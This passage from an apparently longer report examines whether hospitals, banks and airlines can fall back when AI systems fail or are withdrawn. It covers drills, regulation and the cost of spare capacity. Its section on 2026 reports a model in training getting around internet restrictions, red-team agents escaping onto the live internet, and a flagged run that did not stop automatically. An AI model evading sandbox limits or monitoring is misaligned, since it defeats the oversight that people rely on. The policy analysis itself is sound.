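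Then the hospital holds a drill. The pharmacists are out of practice and check 12 prescriptions an hour instead of 15, so even with the long hours they would check only 1,152. The fallback would leave 48 urgent prescriptions unchecked on the first day. To pass, the hospital would have to train four more pharmacists and get everyone back to 15 prescriptions an hour. Sixteen pharmacists working at that rate for five hours each would check exactly 1,200.

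The shared software is a separate problem that more practice won't fix. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control of an AI system and recovery from its failure. The hospital would need a printed reference book, or software that runs on a different system.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the company's own platforms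 the next day. It had been unavailable there for about 18 days, and customers using it through other companies' cloud services waited longer.

Users could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, as the company told customers on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days was also too short for an office to dismiss staff or cancel its older tools, so most users probably lost only some convenience and a few half-finished projects. The law firm Steptoe concluded that businesses should not let anything critical depend on a single model. That is good advice, but a second supplier may not be enough. A Spanish hospital whose main system and backup come from two different American companies could lose both to a single order of this kind.

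Anthropic thought the order was a mistake because less capable models could find the same software flaws. It warned that recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would essentially stop every developer from releasing new ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order was a false alarm that did users little harm. Governments can act on weak evidence with little risk when a model is three days old, but the same mistake could do serious harm after people have depended on a model for a few years.

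The service also came back with a new filter, which blocked the reported technique but stopped harmless programming requests more often. For a short period, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic extended that period to 12 July after complaints (Android Authority, 2026). A hospital should therefore plan for a system that comes back with new limits or a higher price, as well as for one that disappears.

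OpenAI's September pause seems to have mainly affected its own researchers, whose work on its most capable models had to wait. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for those models after a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. ChatGPT's users apparently needed no replacement, since the new restrictions applied to research environments separate from those that customers use, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

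Stopping the training run that had caused the trouble was less orderly. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. Checking only whether OpenAI had an off switch would have missed this weakness, but a drill might have exposed it.

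OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. During the pause, it had AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape onto the live internet. The company says it closed those escape routes. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs to those weaknesses. The company expects to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

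Both events show that people can still withdraw a new model when older ones can do most of its work. They are poor evidence that a hospital could withdraw a system it has relied on for five years.

### Practice without the machine

Airlines have more experience than most industries of keeping people ready to take over from automation. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it had seen an increase in manual handling errors. The alert was only advice, and in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. But the FAA also issued a binding rule in November 2013. Since March 2019 it has required American airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings and to recover from a full stall, the combination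 that the Air France crew failed to handle in 2009. The alert and the rule don't cover private pilots or other professions that work with automation.

Practice needs to cover the skills most likely to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control skills had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that the hospital's drills should focus more on spotting dangerous prescriptions than on filling in paper forms.

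Pharmacists could practise this without putting patients at risk by checking some prescriptions before they see the AI's answer. The AI would still catch what they missed, and the hospital would learn how often that happened. The hospital would also need an occasional full rehearsal, because this exercise doesn't test whether prescriptions would reach the pharmacists if the network were down.

Much of the evidence that manual operation can work comes from emergencies. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, workers kept many of its plants running by hand. The BBC reported that some plants relied on older employees and returning retirees who remembered the paper system. The attack still cost the company about £45 million. Manual operation evidently can work, but Norsk Hydro was lucky that people who knew how to do it were still around.

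### Exit plans and second suppliers

Banks in the European Union must by law prepare for losing a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside computer service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house. Firms must test the plan and review it periodically. They must also test their wider continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest firms must include a switch to their backup systems in those tests. These requirements also apply to any AI service that a bank relies on for a critical function.

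These duties come close to the hospital's test, but DORA imposes them only on finance. Hospitals and larger food companies fall under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which requires much less detailed continuity planning.

An exit plan that works for one bank may fail when several banks need it at once. Suppose ten banks share a supplier and all plan to move to the same backup, which has room for two. Each bank could pass its own test, but eight would be stranded if the first supplier failed. DORA partly addresses this by letting European regulators oversee suppliers they consider critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

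Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of its financial system. Under rules in force since 1 January 2025, they must map what their own services depend on, test whether they could keep going through a severe disruption, and rehearse their response to an incident. But the rules bind only suppliers that the Treasury designates, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any. The regime also leaves out companies that supply only hospitals, shops or transport, however many people depend on them.

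A second AI supplier protects a bank best when the first one stops working. It helps less when the first one gives wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### When the overseer only signs

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act limits how far organisations can delegate to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, reject their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

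These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

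The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems leave out most everyday systems. A program that orders a supermarket's food is unlikely to count as high-risk, because food supply is not among the listed uses. Where Article 14 does apply, it requires a way to stop the system but does not require a replacement. A hospital could comply fully and still have nobody able to check prescriptions after turning the system off.

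Critics also doubt that the overseer will do more than approve what the machine recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by legitimizing flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the system. The experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice support his doubts.

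The share of an AI's decisions that a person approves doesn't show whether she is checking them. If a hospital's AI gets 1% of prescriptions wrong, a pharmacist who catches every mistake will approve 99% of them, and one who reads nothing will approve 100%. The hospital could tell them apart by planting errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners. If the pharmacists catch 45 out of 50 planted errors, their review is worth having, but if they catch only five, the hospital should change how they work or stop counting them as a safeguard.

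Some decisions may be worth keeping away from AI altogether, especially those about the fallback. If the hospital also used AI to plan its budget, the program might recommend cutting the manual practice to save money. A person responsible for patient safety should have to make that decision and record the reasons.

### Paying for spare capacity

The usual objection to all these measures is their cost. Suppose each of the 16 pharmacists spends four hours a month checking prescriptions by hand, and an hour of their time costs £40. The hospital would pay

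$$16 \times 4 \times 12 \times £40 = £30{,}720$$

a year. If the AI system fails for several weeks once in twenty years, the practice pays for itself as long as it prevents about £614,000 of losses each time. When Change Healthcare went down in 2024, many American hospitals were losing more revenue than that every day.

Paying four extra full-time pharmacists just to wait would cost about £291,000 a year, more than nine times as much as the practice. Spare capacity is therefore cheapest when the people who would take over have other useful work in the meantime. If AI does that work too, the spare capacity tends to disappear.

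Spending even £30,720 puts a hospital at a disadvantage if a competitor spends nothing and does just as well in most years. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of this disadvantage, as DORA does for banks within the EU. Rules are less effective when competitors are in different countries, as AI developers are.

Yet competition didn't stop OpenAI from pausing in September or, in the summer, from halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that during the summer pause the company was also holding back its largest planned training run. A leading developer can evidently stop work for a week or two despite competition, but these pauses interrupted research and training, not products that customers already depended on.
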